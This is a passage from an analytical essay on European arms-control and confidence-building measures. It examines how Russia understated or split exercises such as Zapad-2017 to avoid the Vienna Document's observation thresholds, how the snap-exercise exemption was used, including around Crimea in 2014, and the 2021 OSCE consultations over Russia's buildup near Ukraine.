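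Since then the two sides have argued about the line itself. On 21 September 2026 an explosion in the Demilitarized Zone injured three South Korean soldiers. Seoul blamed North Korean mines, and the US-led United Nations Command called the incident an armistice violation (Yi, 2026, *President keeps NK dialogue push amid DMZ mine dispute*). In October South Korea again offered military talks to establish where the line runs (Park, 2026, *Seoul again proposes talks with North Korea on border lines*). Experts doubted that either side would make the necessary concessions (Hwang, 2026, *MDL issue requires concessions unlikely from either side*). In November a retired South Korean general who had negotiated with the North said there was no longer an agreed line (Park, 2026, *Seoul must defend its understanding of border with North Korea, ex-general says*). A disagreement of a few metres matters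 a great deal to soldiers on patrol, though it would hardly affect a buffer five kilometres deep.

### Why some agreements lasted

| Agreement | What requires notice | Notice period | Means of checking in the agreement | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet, 1988 | Any launch of a strategic ballistic missile | 24 hours | None | Reportedly still in use in May 2026 |
| US-Soviet, 1989 | One strategic exercise a year with heavy bombers | 14 days | None | Little public evidence |
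| India-Pakistan, 1991 | Exercises by a division or more | 15 to 60 days | Requests for explanation | No second Brasstacks, several other crises |
| Shanghai, 1996 | Exercises above 25,000 troops, or 9,000 troops entering the zone | 10 days | Yearly data, observers, replies within 7 days | Border inspections still going on in 2017 |
| China-India, 1996 and 2005 | Exercises above about 5,000 troops near the line | 15 days | Clarification within 15 days | Did not prevent the 2020 buildup |
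| Korea, 2018 | Nothing, but it bans larger exercises near the line | None | Checks on removed guard posts | Suspended in 2023 and 2024 |

The number of parties does not explain the difference. The agreements that failed in Ladakh and Korea each had two parties. The Shanghai agreement has five signatories, although it groups Russia and the Central Asian states into a single "Joint Party", with China as the other party.

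Satellites help more, since a government gains little by hiding a launch that the other side will see anyway. But detecting a breach is of limited use if the other government is willing to be caught. Satellites could also see the Chinese buildup in 2020, and South Korea could notice most of the North's violations without them.

Narrow scope probably helped the US-Russian agreement on missile launch notices survive. It is separate from New START and continued after that treaty ended. The Korean agreement covered flights, guns and guard posts together, so when South Korea wanted its surveillance flights back, North Korea dropped everything else too. However, the Shanghai agreement is one of the broadest on the list and has lasted far longer than the Korean one.

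A shared fear of accidental war explains more of the pattern, because it gives the sender its own reason to give notice. A government testing a missile wants the other side to know that it is a test, however bad relations are, but a government moving troops up to a disputed line may want its neighbour to worry. China and Russia had settled most of their border by 1996 and settled the rest in the following decade, so neither had much to gain from alarming the other there. China and India had no such settlement, and their dispute in 2020 was about where the troops were positioned.

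India and Pakistan only partly fit this explanation. They have fought over Kashmir repeatedly but still kept their 1991 agreement, perhaps because it has seldom restricted anything they wanted to do. They have used infiltration, open mobilisation and air strikes against each other, none of which requires disguising an attack as an exercise.

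## Understated and divided exercises, 2008 to 2021

In 2008 Russia resumed holding one very large military exercise every year, rotating it among its military districts. The exercise is called Zapad in the west, Vostok in the east, Tsentr in the centre and Kavkaz in the Caucasus. For exercises in the western and southern districts, which lie inside the zone of application, the defence ministry announced totals of 8,000 to 12,700 troops between 2008 and 2017, below the 13,000 at which a state must invite foreign observers. In *Beyond Zapad 2017*, Litzenberger (2017), a former deputy head of the US mission to NATO, reports that NATO officials told him Russia had declared every exercise since 1991 below 13,000.

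Any army may plan an exercise to fit under the limit, so a low total alone is not suspicious. Russia's totals were doubted partly because Russian officials several times gave much higher numbers during or after an exercise.

### How to stay under 13,000

The simplest way to understate an exercise is to announce only part of it. Before Zapad-2017, Igor Sutyagin, a specialist on the Russian military at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, noticed that the official total left out the airborne forces. He wrote in the second part of RUSI's *Zapad-2017* that their commander had publicly said his headquarters and three divisions would take part. After the exercise, General Salyukov, who commanded the Russian ground forces, told TASS that Russia had "displayed only part of the exercise" and had used many other ranges. An article in *NATO Review* quotes the interview.

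A government can also give the parts of an exercise different names or commanders. In 2009 Russia presented one autumn exercise, Osen, as three separate exercises called Zapad, Ladoga and Kavkaz. Norberg and Simpson (2021), in *Zapad 2021 and Russia's Potential for Warfighting*, point out that the Vienna Document does not specify how senior a single "operational command" must be, so the defence ministry could treat each army, or even each division, as a separate command and keep each one below the limits. They would not be surprised if it did this, but they have no orders that prove it.

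A state can also use timing to understate an exercise. After Kavkaz-2016, TASS reported that more than 120,000 soldiers and civilians had taken part, but no more than 12,500 in the southern area at any one time. The Vienna Document also counts peak numbers, but across the whole activity rather than in one area, so the 12,500 figure is valid under that rule only if the troops elsewhere were doing something separate. Litzenberger adds that Russia often began moving and training troops well before the declared dates and continued well after them.

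When an exercise crosses a border, each host can count only the troops on its own soil, as Russia did in 2017. A state can also hold part of its training outside the zone, where no threshold applies. Russia announced 155,000 participants for Vostok-2014 and 300,000 for Vostok-2018, both in the far east. Norberg and Simpson doubt that the same army, with the same training needs, used only a small fraction of those numbers whenever it exercised in the west.

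But the eastern figures may be inflated. In ECFR's *Rehearsals for war*, the Russian military analyst Aleksandr Golts examined a 2013 inspection of the Eastern Military District. The defence ministry first reported 160,000 soldiers with about 1,000 tanks and other armoured vehicles, or one vehicle for every 160 men. It then raised the equipment count to 13,000 pieces, including 5,000 tanks and armoured vehicles. The district had only a little over 1,000 of these, and the minister said 700 railway wagons had carried the reinforcements. Golts suspects that most of the soldiers never left their bases. If so, the eastern totals are a poor guide to the true size of the western exercises.

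### Declared figures and estimates

The people who made outside estimates of these exercises counted in different ways. Sutyagin listed the units in Zapad-2017 one by one in RUSI's *RDS Special*. Kofman's *What actually happened during Zapad 2017* drew on a daily account of the exercise that he had kept on his blog. *Russia’s Zapad 2013 Military Exercise*, edited by Zdanavičius and Czekaj (2015), collects essays by American and northern European specialists. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Exercise Zapad 2017 versus Zapad 2021* covers the last exercise in the table.

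| Exercise | Declared by Russia | Later Russian figure | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kavkaz-2008 | 8,000 | 15,000, cited by RUSI | 40,000 (NATO) |
| Zapad-2009 | 11,900 | None in these sources | 13,000 (NATO) |
| Zapad-2013 | 11,920 | None in these sources | More than 75,000 (Zdanavičius and Czekaj), 90,000 (NATO) |
| Kavkaz-2016 | 12,500 | 120,000, cited by Litzenberger | 120,000 (NATO) |
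| Zapad-2017 | 12,700 | None in these sources | 45,000 (Kofman), 48,000 (RUSI), 60,000 to 70,000 (NATO) |
| Zapad-2021 | 200,000 | 20,000 at one training area | 200,000 (Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service) |

Several of these numbers are less reliable than they look. NATO's 40,000 for Kavkaz-2008 seems to be the force that fought in Georgia from 7 August, five days after the exercise ended. The later Russian figure of 15,000 is a better comparison with the declared 8,000, and the gap still matters. An exercise of 8,000 troops required neither notice nor observers, while 15,000 land troops in a single exercise would have required both. A Russian general, Yuri Netkachev, told a newspaper at the time that the figures were "officially underestimated" to avoid inviting foreign observers.

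For Zapad-2013, the foreword to the essay collection gives more than 75,000 participants from Russia and Belarus, and one contributor, citing unnamed Westerners, gives about 70,000. The summary of findings gives a more cautious estimate of at least three times the official figure, which it gives as 12,500, so at least 37,500. The contributors also counted a Northern Fleet exercise, readiness checks and Interior Ministry troops, which Russia had not officially included.

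The sources also disagree about how many participants Russia admitted after Kavkaz-2016. Sutyagin gives 222,000, but Norberg, Simpson and Litzenberger all found 120,000 in Russian statements, so the lower figure is probably right.

### Zapad-2017 on both sides of the border

In July 2017 Russian officials briefed the NATO-Russia Council on the coming Zapad exercise, and NATO officials described their own exercise, Trident Javelin (NATO (2017)). Russia and Belarus announced that 12,700 troops would take part from 14 to 20 September. OSW, a research institute in Warsaw, divides this total into 7,200 Belarusians and 5,500 Russians, with about 3,000 of the Russians due to go to Belarus. Sutyagin's article from before the exercise, the first part of RUSI's *Zapad-2017*, lists the equipment.

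| | In Belarus | In Russia | Total | Observers required from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troops | 10,200 | 2,500 | 12,700 | 13,000 |
| Tanks | 140 | 110 | 250 | 300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 230 | 200 | 430 | 500 |
| Guns | 150 | 50 | 200 | 250 |

Even added together, the declared forces were below every threshold for inviting observers. Belarus notified the OSCE of the exercise, but Russia did not, arguing that few of the troops would be on its territory.

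Belarus invited military attachés and observers from many countries, the OSCE and the Red Cross, as well as major Western news organisations, although its figures did not require it to. Giles (2018) writes in *Russia Hit Multiple Targets with Zapad-2017* that Belarus had also placed the exercise on ranges across the middle of the country to keep Russian troops from coming close to its neighbours. Visitors watched parts of the exercise. On 19 September, the day before it ended, a Belarusian general told them that 10,175 troops were taking part in Belarus, about 3,100 of them Russian, and that the Russians had brought 98 of the 138 tanks.

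A Swedish observer interviewed in DW's *Zapad-2017* believed the Belarusian authorities but did not think anyone on the ground could tell 12,700 soldiers from 13,061. Observers would notice an extra division, but they cannot tell whether a total is a few hundred above or below the threshold, and the declared figure was only 300 below it.

Russia offered much less on its own side of the border. It invited attachés to a closely controlled visitors' day near St Petersburg and treated this as equal to the Vienna Document's observation programme. Litzenberger dismisses such one-day events as window dressing. Russia had held one in occupied Crimea during Kavkaz-2016. NATO's attachés stayed away, but a pro-Kremlin outlet published an old photograph that made it look as if they had come.

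Some of the worst fears about Zapad-2017 proved wrong. Ukrainian officials claimed that most of the Russian troops had stayed in Belarus. The Belarusian defence ministry said the last of them left on 28 September. A month later, at a press conference after another meeting of the Council, NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said he had seen no evidence that any had stayed (NATO). He also said the allies had told Russia that the troop numbers, the scenario and the area all differed from its briefing.

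### Why the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 240,000

Before the exercise, Ukraine spoke of up to 240,000 troops, Lithuania of 140,000 and the Polish general staff of around 100,000. Stoltenberg and the German defence minister also used 100,000. Sutyagin expected 65,000 to 70,000. Afterwards, he and Kofman used open sources to make independent estimates of 48,000 and 45,000 respectively.

Part of the early error came from counting whole units when only some of their soldiers went. Sutyagin had matched the tanks and vehicles that Russia declared on its own territory to two full regiments and a reconnaissance battalion, which would have about 4,700 men instead of the declared 2,500. With the troops in Belarus, that made 14,900, already above the threshold. But his list after the exercise shows that the two regiments, which had 4,475 men, each sent one battalion-sized group, for a total of 1,080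 men. He had also expected three airborne divisions with at least 19,000 men, but his later list has roughly 3,000. Oxford Analytica's *Russian war games may alarm but have limited scope* had warned of this mistake and noted that Russian officials make it too. According to Kofman, the Russian military press announced entire formations that then contributed a few battalions.

People also drew the wrong conclusion from Russia's orders for railway wagons. Russia ordered 4,162 wagons for transport to and from Belarus in 2017, compared with 125 in 2015 and 50 in 2016, and Sutyagin calculated that they could carry another tank division. Kofman later concluded that Russia had used far fewer than it ordered, perhaps because it had planned a larger exercise in 2016 and then scaled it back. Russian Defense Policy, a blog, cites a count of 1,254 wagons for the exercise, almost the same as in 2013.

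Analysts also disagreed about which people and places to count. Sutyagin's 48,000 covers some 4,800 sailors on identified ships, over 3,000 soldiers on the Pacific island of Sakhalin, several headquarters staffs and up to 10,000 artillery troops elsewhere in western Russia. Only about 23,000 of his total were in the areas officially set aside for Zapad. Kofman left out Sakhalin, which accounts for most of the difference between their totals. The National Guard and territorial reserves were holding civil defence exercises at the same time, and Oxford Analytica thought these could add 20,000. Petraitis, a Lithuanian defence official, treats Zapad as a test of plans for a whole war in three stages, and anyone who counts on that basis will get a larger number.

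The figure of 100,000 had the least evidence behind it. Kofman told the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs in *Zapad 2017* that journalists seem to have started from the estimates for 2013, reached about 90,000 and rounded up. American military estimates in the press that spring ran from 70,000 to 100,000, according to Business Insider's *Here's what we know about the reported 100,000 Russian troops*, and many people repeated only the top of the range. Giles found no visible evidence for the 100,000 figure. Jamestown Foundation's *Zapad 2017* also calls it massively exaggerated, but says with equal certainty that Russia's claim to have stayed under 13,000 was false. OSW read the still higher Ukrainian numbers as an attempt to rally the West.

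Russian officials could point to the exaggeration when anyone questioned their own figures, and Kofman worried that allies who had heard too many false alarms would react slowly to a real one. *NATO Review* replied that participating States should not have to estimate the size of one another's exercises. That is fair, but senior officials who repeated a number should still have said how uncertain it was.

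### Breach or loophole

In October 2017 Russia's ambassador to NATO, Alexander Grushko, complained that the allies were "counting all the military activities" in Russia as part of Zapad (Nordwall (2017), in *NATO Challenges Russia on Scope of War Games*). The Russian defence ministry had already called the figure of 100,000 baseless and said that its deployments stayed within the limits. Grushko had a point, because ships' crews and troops on Sakhalin do not count towards the threshold. Russian units also hold tests and drills every September whether or not there is a Zapad, so comparing 12,700 with 48,000 cannot show a breach.

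A narrower count, limited to Belarus and the three ranges Russia itself had announced on its territory as part of Zapad, is harder to dispute. The Russian ranges were Luzhsky and Strugi Krasnye in the north-west, and Pravdinsky in Kaliningrad. Sutyagin's entries for them add up to about 7,100 soldiers, almost three times the 2,500 declared. With the 10,175 in Belarus, the total is about 17,300, excluding ships' crews and distant garrisons. It would fall below 13,000 only if Sutyagin had overcounted the troops at the Russian ranges by a factor of about two and a half. He has overcounted before, but for most units in this list he had already counted only the battalions that took part.

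None of the conditions for counting troops together, such as a single command, mentions a border. The two governments had announced the ranges as one exercise with one total. Kofman also describes the Russian General Staff setting up a joint command over a battle space 600 kilometres wide. Giles argues that all future Russian exercises should strictly count as being under one command, because Russia boasts of directing its forces centrally from a control centre in Moscow. That argument is too broad, since it would mean that any army with a working general staff never holds more than one exercise at a time. But the announced ranges can be counted together without it, and Russia probably did break its commitment to invite observers in 2017. Sutyagin wrote only of a possible violation, and no outsider can be certain without seeing the orders.

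The case is less clear for Kavkaz-2016. Its total of 120,000 soldiers and civilians was spread across Russia and over several stages, so each activity inside the zone could have involved fewer than 13,000 land troops. That would be surprising, but the published figures do not rule it out. For exercises like this, it is safer to say that Russia used the wording of the Vienna Document to defeat the document's purpose. Stoltenberg seemed to accept the distinction in October 2017, when he asked Russia to keep to "both the letter and the intention" of the document and said that the states should close loopholes, including the thresholds for observation.

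Russia had reasons to avoid observers even when it planned no attack. Litzenberger suggests that the secrecy keeps the West uncertain and lets Moscow decide how the public first sees a new weapon. It also hides failures, such as the helicopter that accidentally fired at spectators during Zapad-2017. Kofman, writing for the European Leadership Network, thinks that the General Staff blurs where an exercise begins and ends to escape the Vienna Document's rules.

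### NATO and Swedish exercises by the same standard

Russian officials have also complained that NATO runs linked exercises under separate names. The United States counts each exercise in a series separately, which gives the complaint some support. Giles, who is unsympathetic to the Russian position, warns that adding up NATO's activities the way some people added up Russia's would wrongly combine many small, unrelated exercises into one.

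Sweden, which was not yet in NATO, offers a closer parallel. In the same month as Zapad-2017 it held Aurora 17, in which more than 20,000 troops trained across the south of the country (ICDS, *The Strategic Ramifications of the Aurora 17 Exercise in Sweden*, 2017). The Swedish observer in Belarus told DW that Sweden had notified about 12,400, leaving out naval and air forces. That was about 600 below the threshold for observers, so a hostile reader could call it evasion. But the gap between Sweden's public and notified figures was much smaller than Russia's, and the observer explained it freely.

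NATO members differ from Russia mainly in what they do when an exercise is clearly large enough to require observation. In 2017 the United States led Saber Guardian, with some 25,000 troops, and the organisers held the observation the Vienna Document requires. In the autumn of 2018 around 50,000 people took part in NATO's Trident Juncture, in and around Norway. Norway gave notice of the exercise and invited observers from the OSCE states, and Russia and Belarus sent officers. By 2017, according to OSCE data cited by Litzenberger, Russia had never held an observation for an exercise of more than 13,000 troops.

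In 2013, Russian officials presented Zapad as the counterpart of NATO's Steadfast Jazz. Steadfast Jazz had about 6,000 troops, roughly half of even the official Russian figure for Zapad.

### The announcement of 2021

In the summer of 2021 Norberg and Simpson expected Russia to understate the size of the next Zapad exercise, as usual. They wrote that it would be sensational if the defence ministry announced something like 100,000 to 150,000 participants, but the ministry announced about 200,000. A sign of the change had come with Kavkaz-2020, for which the ministry gave a figure of 79,500, far above its earlier figures for the south.

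The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service concluded that Zapad had doubled in size since 2017, but it used 100,000 troops as the 2017 figure, although Kofman and Sutyagin had found fewer than half as many years earlier. If the Russian total for 2021 was inflated as well, the growth is unknown. General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, gave a more useful number. He said that 20,000 troops exercised on 13 September at Mulino, a training area in the Nizhny Novgorod region, well inside the zone. Some of them may have belonged to the air force, but if two-thirds were land troops in a single activity, Mulino alone exceeded the threshold for observers, whatever Russia called the rest of the exercise.

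## Snap exercises and the no-notice exemption, 2013 to 2021

A government can also avoid giving advance notice by not warning its own soldiers, without dividing an exercise or understating its size. Paragraph 32 of the CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) exempts exercises "carried out without advance notice to the troops involved" from the 42-day rule and requires notice only "at the time the troops involved commence such activities". The exemption is now paragraph 41 of the Vienna Document, in nearly the same words. Paragraph 58 adds that the host need not invite observers to such an exercise unless it lasts more than 72 hours.

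### What the exemption changes

The archive CVCE (2005) reproduces the 1999 text of the Vienna Document, which sets these duties for the two kinds of exercise:

| | Ordinary exercise | Exercise without warning to the troops |
|---|---|---|
| Notice, from 9,000 troops | 42 days ahead | When the troops start |
| Invitations to observers, from 13,000 troops | 42 days ahead | With the notice, if the exercise will last more than 72 hours |
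| Replies to invitations | 21 days ahead | Within three days |

The exemption changes when a state must give notice, but the notice must still contain the same information. A defence minister who only announces the total number of troops on television has therefore not given notice.

Suppose 20,000 troops leave their barracks at 8 a.m. on a Monday, without warning, for a single exercise. Their government must send a notice that morning. If the troops go home by 8 a.m. on Thursday, the government does not have to admit observers. If they stay until Saturday, it must admit them from Thursday, but only while at least 13,000 troops, or enough tanks or guns, are still taking part. A government that wants to avoid observation can end the exercise after 71 hours or send half the troops home on the third day.

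Another state could get a team there sooner by demanding an inspection. But only three are available a year, so other governments can't respond to every alert this way.

Armies wanted the exemption because an exercise is a poor test of readiness when the unit knows it is coming. With six weeks' notice, a commander can cancel leave, borrow spare parts and repair trucks that would otherwise have broken down. A government that sends written notice to more than fifty foreign states is unlikely to surprise its own regiments. This concern was serious for NATO in the 1980s, because its plans for defending West Germany required troops to leave their barracks and reach the border within hours or days.

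Notice is supposed to tell neighbours something about a government's plans, but the exemption depends on what the soldiers know. A general staff can prepare a snap exercise for months, choose the week for political reasons and still qualify. Any participating State can use this gap, and the US Joint Staff instruction of 2022 explicitly tells American commanders how. It keeps alerts out of the annual calendar "even if higher headquarters pre-plans them".

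The text also does not define "advance notice". A regiment told at 8 a.m. that it will move at noon has had four hours' warning, but presumably still qualifies for the exemption. It is less clear whether the exemption still applies when more units join on the second day, after the whole army has heard about the exercise. Outsiders cannot check how much warning the troops had without knowing when each commander received the order.

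### Russia's readiness checks

In February 2013 the Russian defence ministry ordered a snap exercise in the Central and Southern Military Districts, the largest of its kind in two decades. Anthony's *Confidence- and security-building measures in Europe*, in SIPRI's 2015 yearbook, counts six snap exercises in 2013 and lists others in February, April, June, September and December 2014. Russia held twenty in 2015, according to *Russian snap exercises in the High North*, a case study by StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga.

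Russian officials said they were testing the results of the military reforms that began in 2008. The reforms were meant to produce a smaller army that could react much faster and was better suited to regional conflicts than to a war with a major power. Surprise alerts are an obvious way to test such reforms. After the first one, General Gerasimov complained that duty officers had been slow to pass on the alert and that equipment had failed, faults that a unit warned in advance would have tried to hide.

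The military reasons were probably genuine, but they do not fully explain why many of Russia's readiness tests involved tens of thousands of troops, since such a test can be quite small. The StratCom study lists other possible motives, including impressing the public at home, deterring NATO and seeing how its members react to a sudden movement of forces. It also suggests that Russia may have wanted its neighbours to get used to exercises on this scale.

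### February 2014

Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, fled Kyiv in late February 2014 after months of protests. On 26 February President Vladimir Putin ordered a snap exercise in Russia's Western Military District, which borders Ukraine, and in parts of the Central Military District. The defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said the exercise would involve about 150,000 troops, up to 880 tanks, 90 aircraft and 80 ships, and had no connection with events in Ukraine. It was to last until 3 March. Early on 27 February, armed men without insignia seized Crimea's parliament and government buildings.

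Anthony, relying on the Russian military analyst Anton Lavrov, writes that the exercise appears to have put in position some of the forces that later took part in the Crimean operation, and that it provided a "smokescreen" for moving special forces and airborne troops into the peninsula. The account is plausible, because a transport aircraft carrying paratroopers south does not stand out when units all over western Russia are on the move. The troops near Ukraine's northern and eastern borders also gave the new government in Kyiv reason to fear a much larger invasion if it fought for Crimea.

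The total of 150,000 may be inflated, as Golts suspected the 2013 figures for the far east were. But the force that took Crimea was far smaller, so the exercise would have provided cover even with many fewer troops.

A strict 42-day rule would have required notice by 15 January, when Yanukovych was still in office and Moscow had no reason to plan for his fall. Russia would have had to forgo the exercise or openly break the rule. Either outcome would have helped Ukraine a little, since an open breach is a clearer warning than an exercise that may be legal. The rule would not have revealed the operation in Crimea, because a notice describes only the announced exercise.

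Russia may have broken the observation rule even with the exemption. The 72 hours ran out on 1 March, two days before the exercise was due to end, and 880 tanks are nearly three times the number that requires observers. The OSCE data that Litzenberger cites include no observation of a Russian exercise this large. Russia's best defence would be that the tanks belonged to several separate activities, some of them east of the Urals and outside the zone. Without a list of the units and their commands, outsiders cannot rule that out.

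### The officers who could not enter Crimea

Within days, Ukraine invoked Chapter III of the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain its unusual military activity. It also invited all the OSCE states, under paragraph 18, to send military personnel on voluntary visits to areas of concern. Russia's replies did not satisfy Ukraine or Western governments. The invitation worked much better, at least at first. The visit began on 5 March with 35 unarmed people from 18 states, and by its end on 20 March, 30 states had sent 56 people.

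The visitors gathered in Odesa and tried to drive into Crimea. Armed men turned them back at the checkpoints several days in a row, and on 8 March fired warning shots. The American ambassador to the OSCE, Daniel Baer, later said that the visitors had seen equipment near the crossings that suggested Russian soldiers were there. Putin had said on 4 March that the men in unmarked uniforms were local self-defence forces. In April he acknowledged that Russian servicemen had backed them.

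Paragraph 18 works only if the host controls the ground. In Crimea, Ukraine was the host but Russian troops held the roads. A formal inspection would have met the same obstacle, although the wording on inspections is stronger. Under paragraph 82 in CVCE's copy, representatives of any foreign forces in the inspected area "will co-operate with the receiving State". Russia would have had a duty to help inspectors in Crimea, but it denied having sent the troops and so would probably not have escorted inspectors to them.

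Inspectors did reach the Russian side of the border, and Anatoly Antonov, a Russian deputy defence minister, said later in March that foreign teams, including Ukrainians, had found no undeclared large-scale activity there. If so, they were inspecting an area where Russia was willing to show them troops, while the invasion was taking place elsewhere.

The visits were still useful. Before 5 March, a government that wanted to avoid a quarrel with Moscow could say it did not know what was happening at the crossings. Afterwards, 30 governments had a report from officers they had sent. Local volunteers with nothing to hide would have gained a good deal by letting the officers through, so the refusal cast doubt on the claim that such volunteers were in charge. But the visits took place after the troops had seized the peninsula, and they did not slow the annexation, which Russia completed on 21 March.

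### March 2015

At 8 a.m. Moscow time on 16 March 2015, Russia began a snap exercise of its Northern Fleet, with airborne and other units from the Western Military District. Shoigu announced 38,000 personnel, 3,360 pieces of equipment, 41 warships, 15 submarines and 110 aircraft and helicopters. Units of the Southern Military District and the Baltic Fleet joined the next day. When the exercise ended on 21 March, the Russian total had reached 80,000 personnel, 12,000 pieces of heavy equipment, 65 warships and 220 aircraft. The activity extended from the Arctic islands to Crimea, with more in Sakhalin and the Kurils, outside the zone.

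Norway was then finishing Joint Viking, an exercise of 5,000 troops in Finnmark, the county that borders Russia. It was the largest use of ground forces there since 1967. The United States was about to drive 120 vehicles through six countries, from Estonia to Germany, in an exercise called Dragoon Ride. NATO StratCom COE thinks it reasonable to assume that Russia was responding to both. Russia's neighbours learned of its exercise on the morning it began. Norway and the United States had announced theirs well in advance, although neither came near the 9,000 troops at which notice is required. Norway had been planning Joint Viking since 2013.

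Norwegian officials were calm about it. On 17 March the head of the intelligence service, Lieutenant General Kjell Grandhagen, said that no international agreement required prior notice of such an exercise. The defence minister, Ine Eriksen Søreide, said a little more cautiously on 20 March that it did not look like an exercise that had needed advance notice, "but it was large". Norway made no complaint to the OSCE. But NATO's spokesperson, Oana Lungescu, called the Russian snap exercises a serious concern and contrary to the spirit of the Vienna Document.

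These statements are compatible, and Norway had reasons to keep the dispute small. According to the StratCom study, Norway tries to keep tension low along its own border and relies on the alliance to deter Russia. Norway's judgement is therefore good evidence that any breach was not obvious, but weaker evidence that there was no breach.

The Norwegian statements also dealt only with advance notice, so they did not settle whether Russia gave a proper notice when the troops set out, or whether it should have invited observers after the 72 hours ended at 8 a.m. on 19 March. Both questions depend on how many land troops took part in any single activity. On 20 March the Norwegian channel TV2 reported that the force was nine times as large as Russia had told Norway. If TV2 was comparing the Russian figure with the total of 80,000, Russia had given a number just under 9,000, the threshold for notice.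 Russia would then not have needed the exemption, because it was avoiding the rule through the way it counted troops, as it did with Zapad.

When snap exercises are frequent, each one is also less useful as a warning. Russia held about thirty between 2013 and 2015, according to Anthony and the StratCom study, and only the one in February 2014 is known to have served as cover for an invasion. It was therefore sensible for Norway to treat any one of them as normal, but that habit would also have helped a government that wanted to use the next one as cover.

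### Does the ban on unannounced large exercises apply?

The Vienna Document also bans exercises of more than 40,000 troops that a state did not announce long in advance. For an exercise in February 2014, the first deadline would have been 15 November 2012. No snap exercise could meet such a deadline and remain a surprise, so if the ban applies, every snap exercise of that size breaks it. The ban applies only if snap exercises count as activities "subject to prior notification".

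A footnote in the Stockholm Document, where the ban first appeared, defines the exercises it covers by referring to the chapter on notification. That chapter defines exercises by size and type. It describes those held without warning as "notifiable" too, and exempts them only from the duty to give notice "42 days in advance". On a strict reading, then, the ban covers an alert of 50,000 troops and has no exception for surprise. The ban's purpose supports this reading, since a ban on improvised exercises does little if a government can escape it by not warning its own soldiers.

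A permissive reader can point to the word "prior". Both documents define "notifiable" as "subject to notification", without "prior". A snap exercise is notifiable, but its notice comes when the exercise starts, so it is not prior notice. This also explains why the drafters wrote a separate exception for the first 72 hours into the duty to invite observers but not into the ban, since the duty covers "notifiable" exercises and the ban covers those "subject to prior notification". It would also have been odd for the drafters to abolish all alerts above 40,000 troops without saying so, when they took care to protect alerts everywhere else in the text.

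American practice supports the permissive reading. The United States leaves its alerts out of the annual calendar, and the rule on calendars uses the same phrase as the ban, "subject to prior notification". If the United States omits its alerts because that phrase doesn't cover them, it can't easily argue that the same phrase in the next chapter prohibits Russian ones. It could reply that it omits them because soldiers might hear about a published alert, and that this practical reason has no bearing on the ban.

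The permissive reading fits the wording somewhat better, but its consequences are hard to believe. The limits on how many large exercises a state may hold use the same phrase. If snap exercises fall outside it, a state may hold any number of them, at any size, and need only give notice as each one begins. The negotiators of 1986 probably had much smaller alerts in mind and never considered one of 100,000 troops. Neither a court nor the OSCE can settle the question against Russia's will.

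Even on the strict reading, the announced figures would not prove a breach in 2014 or 2015. The totals included sailors, aircrews and troops outside the zone, while the ban's thresholds cover only land forces in a single activity inside it. The 880 tanks Shoigu announced were also, perhaps by coincidence, 20 short of the 900 that would have triggered the ban on their own.

### NATO's short-notice drills

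NATO began holding more short-notice exercises of its own after the annexation of Crimea. Its leaders agreed at their Wales summit in September 2014 to create a Very High Readiness Joint Task Force, built around a land brigade of about 5,000 troops, and to test it at short notice. In June 2015, about 2,100 soldiers from nine countries took part in its first deployment exercise, in western Poland. Even the whole brigade would have been well below the 9,000-troop threshold for notice, so NATO did not need the exemption for it.

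NATO announced its largest exercises well ahead. The same summit set out plans for an exercise with 25,000 personnel in Italy, Portugal and Spain the following year. This differs from Russian practice, partly because of how the alliance works. Dozens of governments have to agree to a large NATO exercise, find the money and arrange for troops to cross borders, which makes it hard to surprise anyone. Russia can move much larger forces on its president's order, and most of them never leave its territory.

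On the day Russia's March 2015 exercise began, the deputy foreign minister, Alexey Meshkov, complained that NATO drills were destabilising north-eastern Europe, which he called perhaps the most stable region in the world. Anthony describes a cycle in which Russia, NATO members and other European countries all tried to demonstrate the readiness of their forces, and each side accused the other of using exercises to intimidate. The exemption sped up this cycle by letting a government answer a neighbour's exercise with a snap exercise the same week, rather than give 42 days' notice and respond after the neighbour's exercise had ended.

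The practice continued, and in July 2020 the Russian defence ministry announced a snap exercise of 149,755 troops in the west and south. By late that year Western forces were also holding more snap exercises near borders, according to the Wikipedia article *Vienna Document*. A large snap exercise still requires notice when it starts and observers after three days, so the article is wrong to treat such exercises as entirely outside the rules.

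Russia could have made its alerts less alarming while still surprising its own troops. The PIR Center (2022), a Russian research institute, suggested that Moscow could meet some Western concerns without changing the Vienna Document, by being more open about its unannounced readiness checks and allowing full observation of major exercises. Paragraph 58 allows a host to wait 72 hours before admitting observers, but the host can invite them on the first morning, when its troops already know about the exercise.

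## The Russian buildup around Ukraine, 2021 to February 2022

In late March 2021 Russia began moving large forces into occupied Crimea and towards its border with Ukraine. Sergei Shoigu, the defence minister, called the movements a combat readiness check. On 13 April he said that two armies and three airborne formations had reached training areas near Russia's western borders within three weeks, and described the deployment as a response to NATO.

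### The first request, April 2021

Ukraine made a Chapter III request on 7 April, which gave Russia 48 hours to explain what its troops were doing. Russia replied on 9 April, denying any "significant military activity" that it had to report (quoted in Kyiv Post, *Ukraine Triggers Risk Reduction Measure Through OSCE*). On 10 April, 39 states held consultations without Russia. Ukraine then asked the OSCE's two decision-making bodies, the Permanent Council and the Forum for Security Co-operation, to meet jointly, and they did so on 14 April.

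The OSCE's *81e séance (spéciale) commune du Conseil permanent et du Forum* (2021), the French version of the official journal, records the delegations' statements. Ukraine said that Russia had raised its strength in Crimea to 42,000 troops. It also said Russia was preparing to send 12 more battalion-sized groups to the border region, where it already kept 28, along with up to 80 tanks and more than 500 armoured vehicles. The United States put the force in Crimea at 31,500. In the US Mission to the OSCE's *On Russia’s military activities near Ukraine’s border and in Russia-occupied Crimea* (2021), the American delegate, Courtney Austrian, added that Russia itself had declared more than 17,000 troops there. An exercise involving little more than half of those 17,000 would have exceeded the 9,000-troop threshold at which a state must give notice.

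Austria criticised Russia for staying away, but a Russian delegate did attend and read a long statement. The delegate said that the activity was a normal, planned part of the last phase of winter training, that it took place on Russian territory and did not affect anyone else's security, and that the defence ministry had published its aims. The delegate accused Western states of showing an exaggerated interest in routine exercises with minimal weapons and personnel while ignoring the roughly 60,000 Ukrainian soldiers near the front line in Donbas. The delegate also said that Ukraine had kept up to 70,000 troops in the field for seven years without giving notice or inviting observers.

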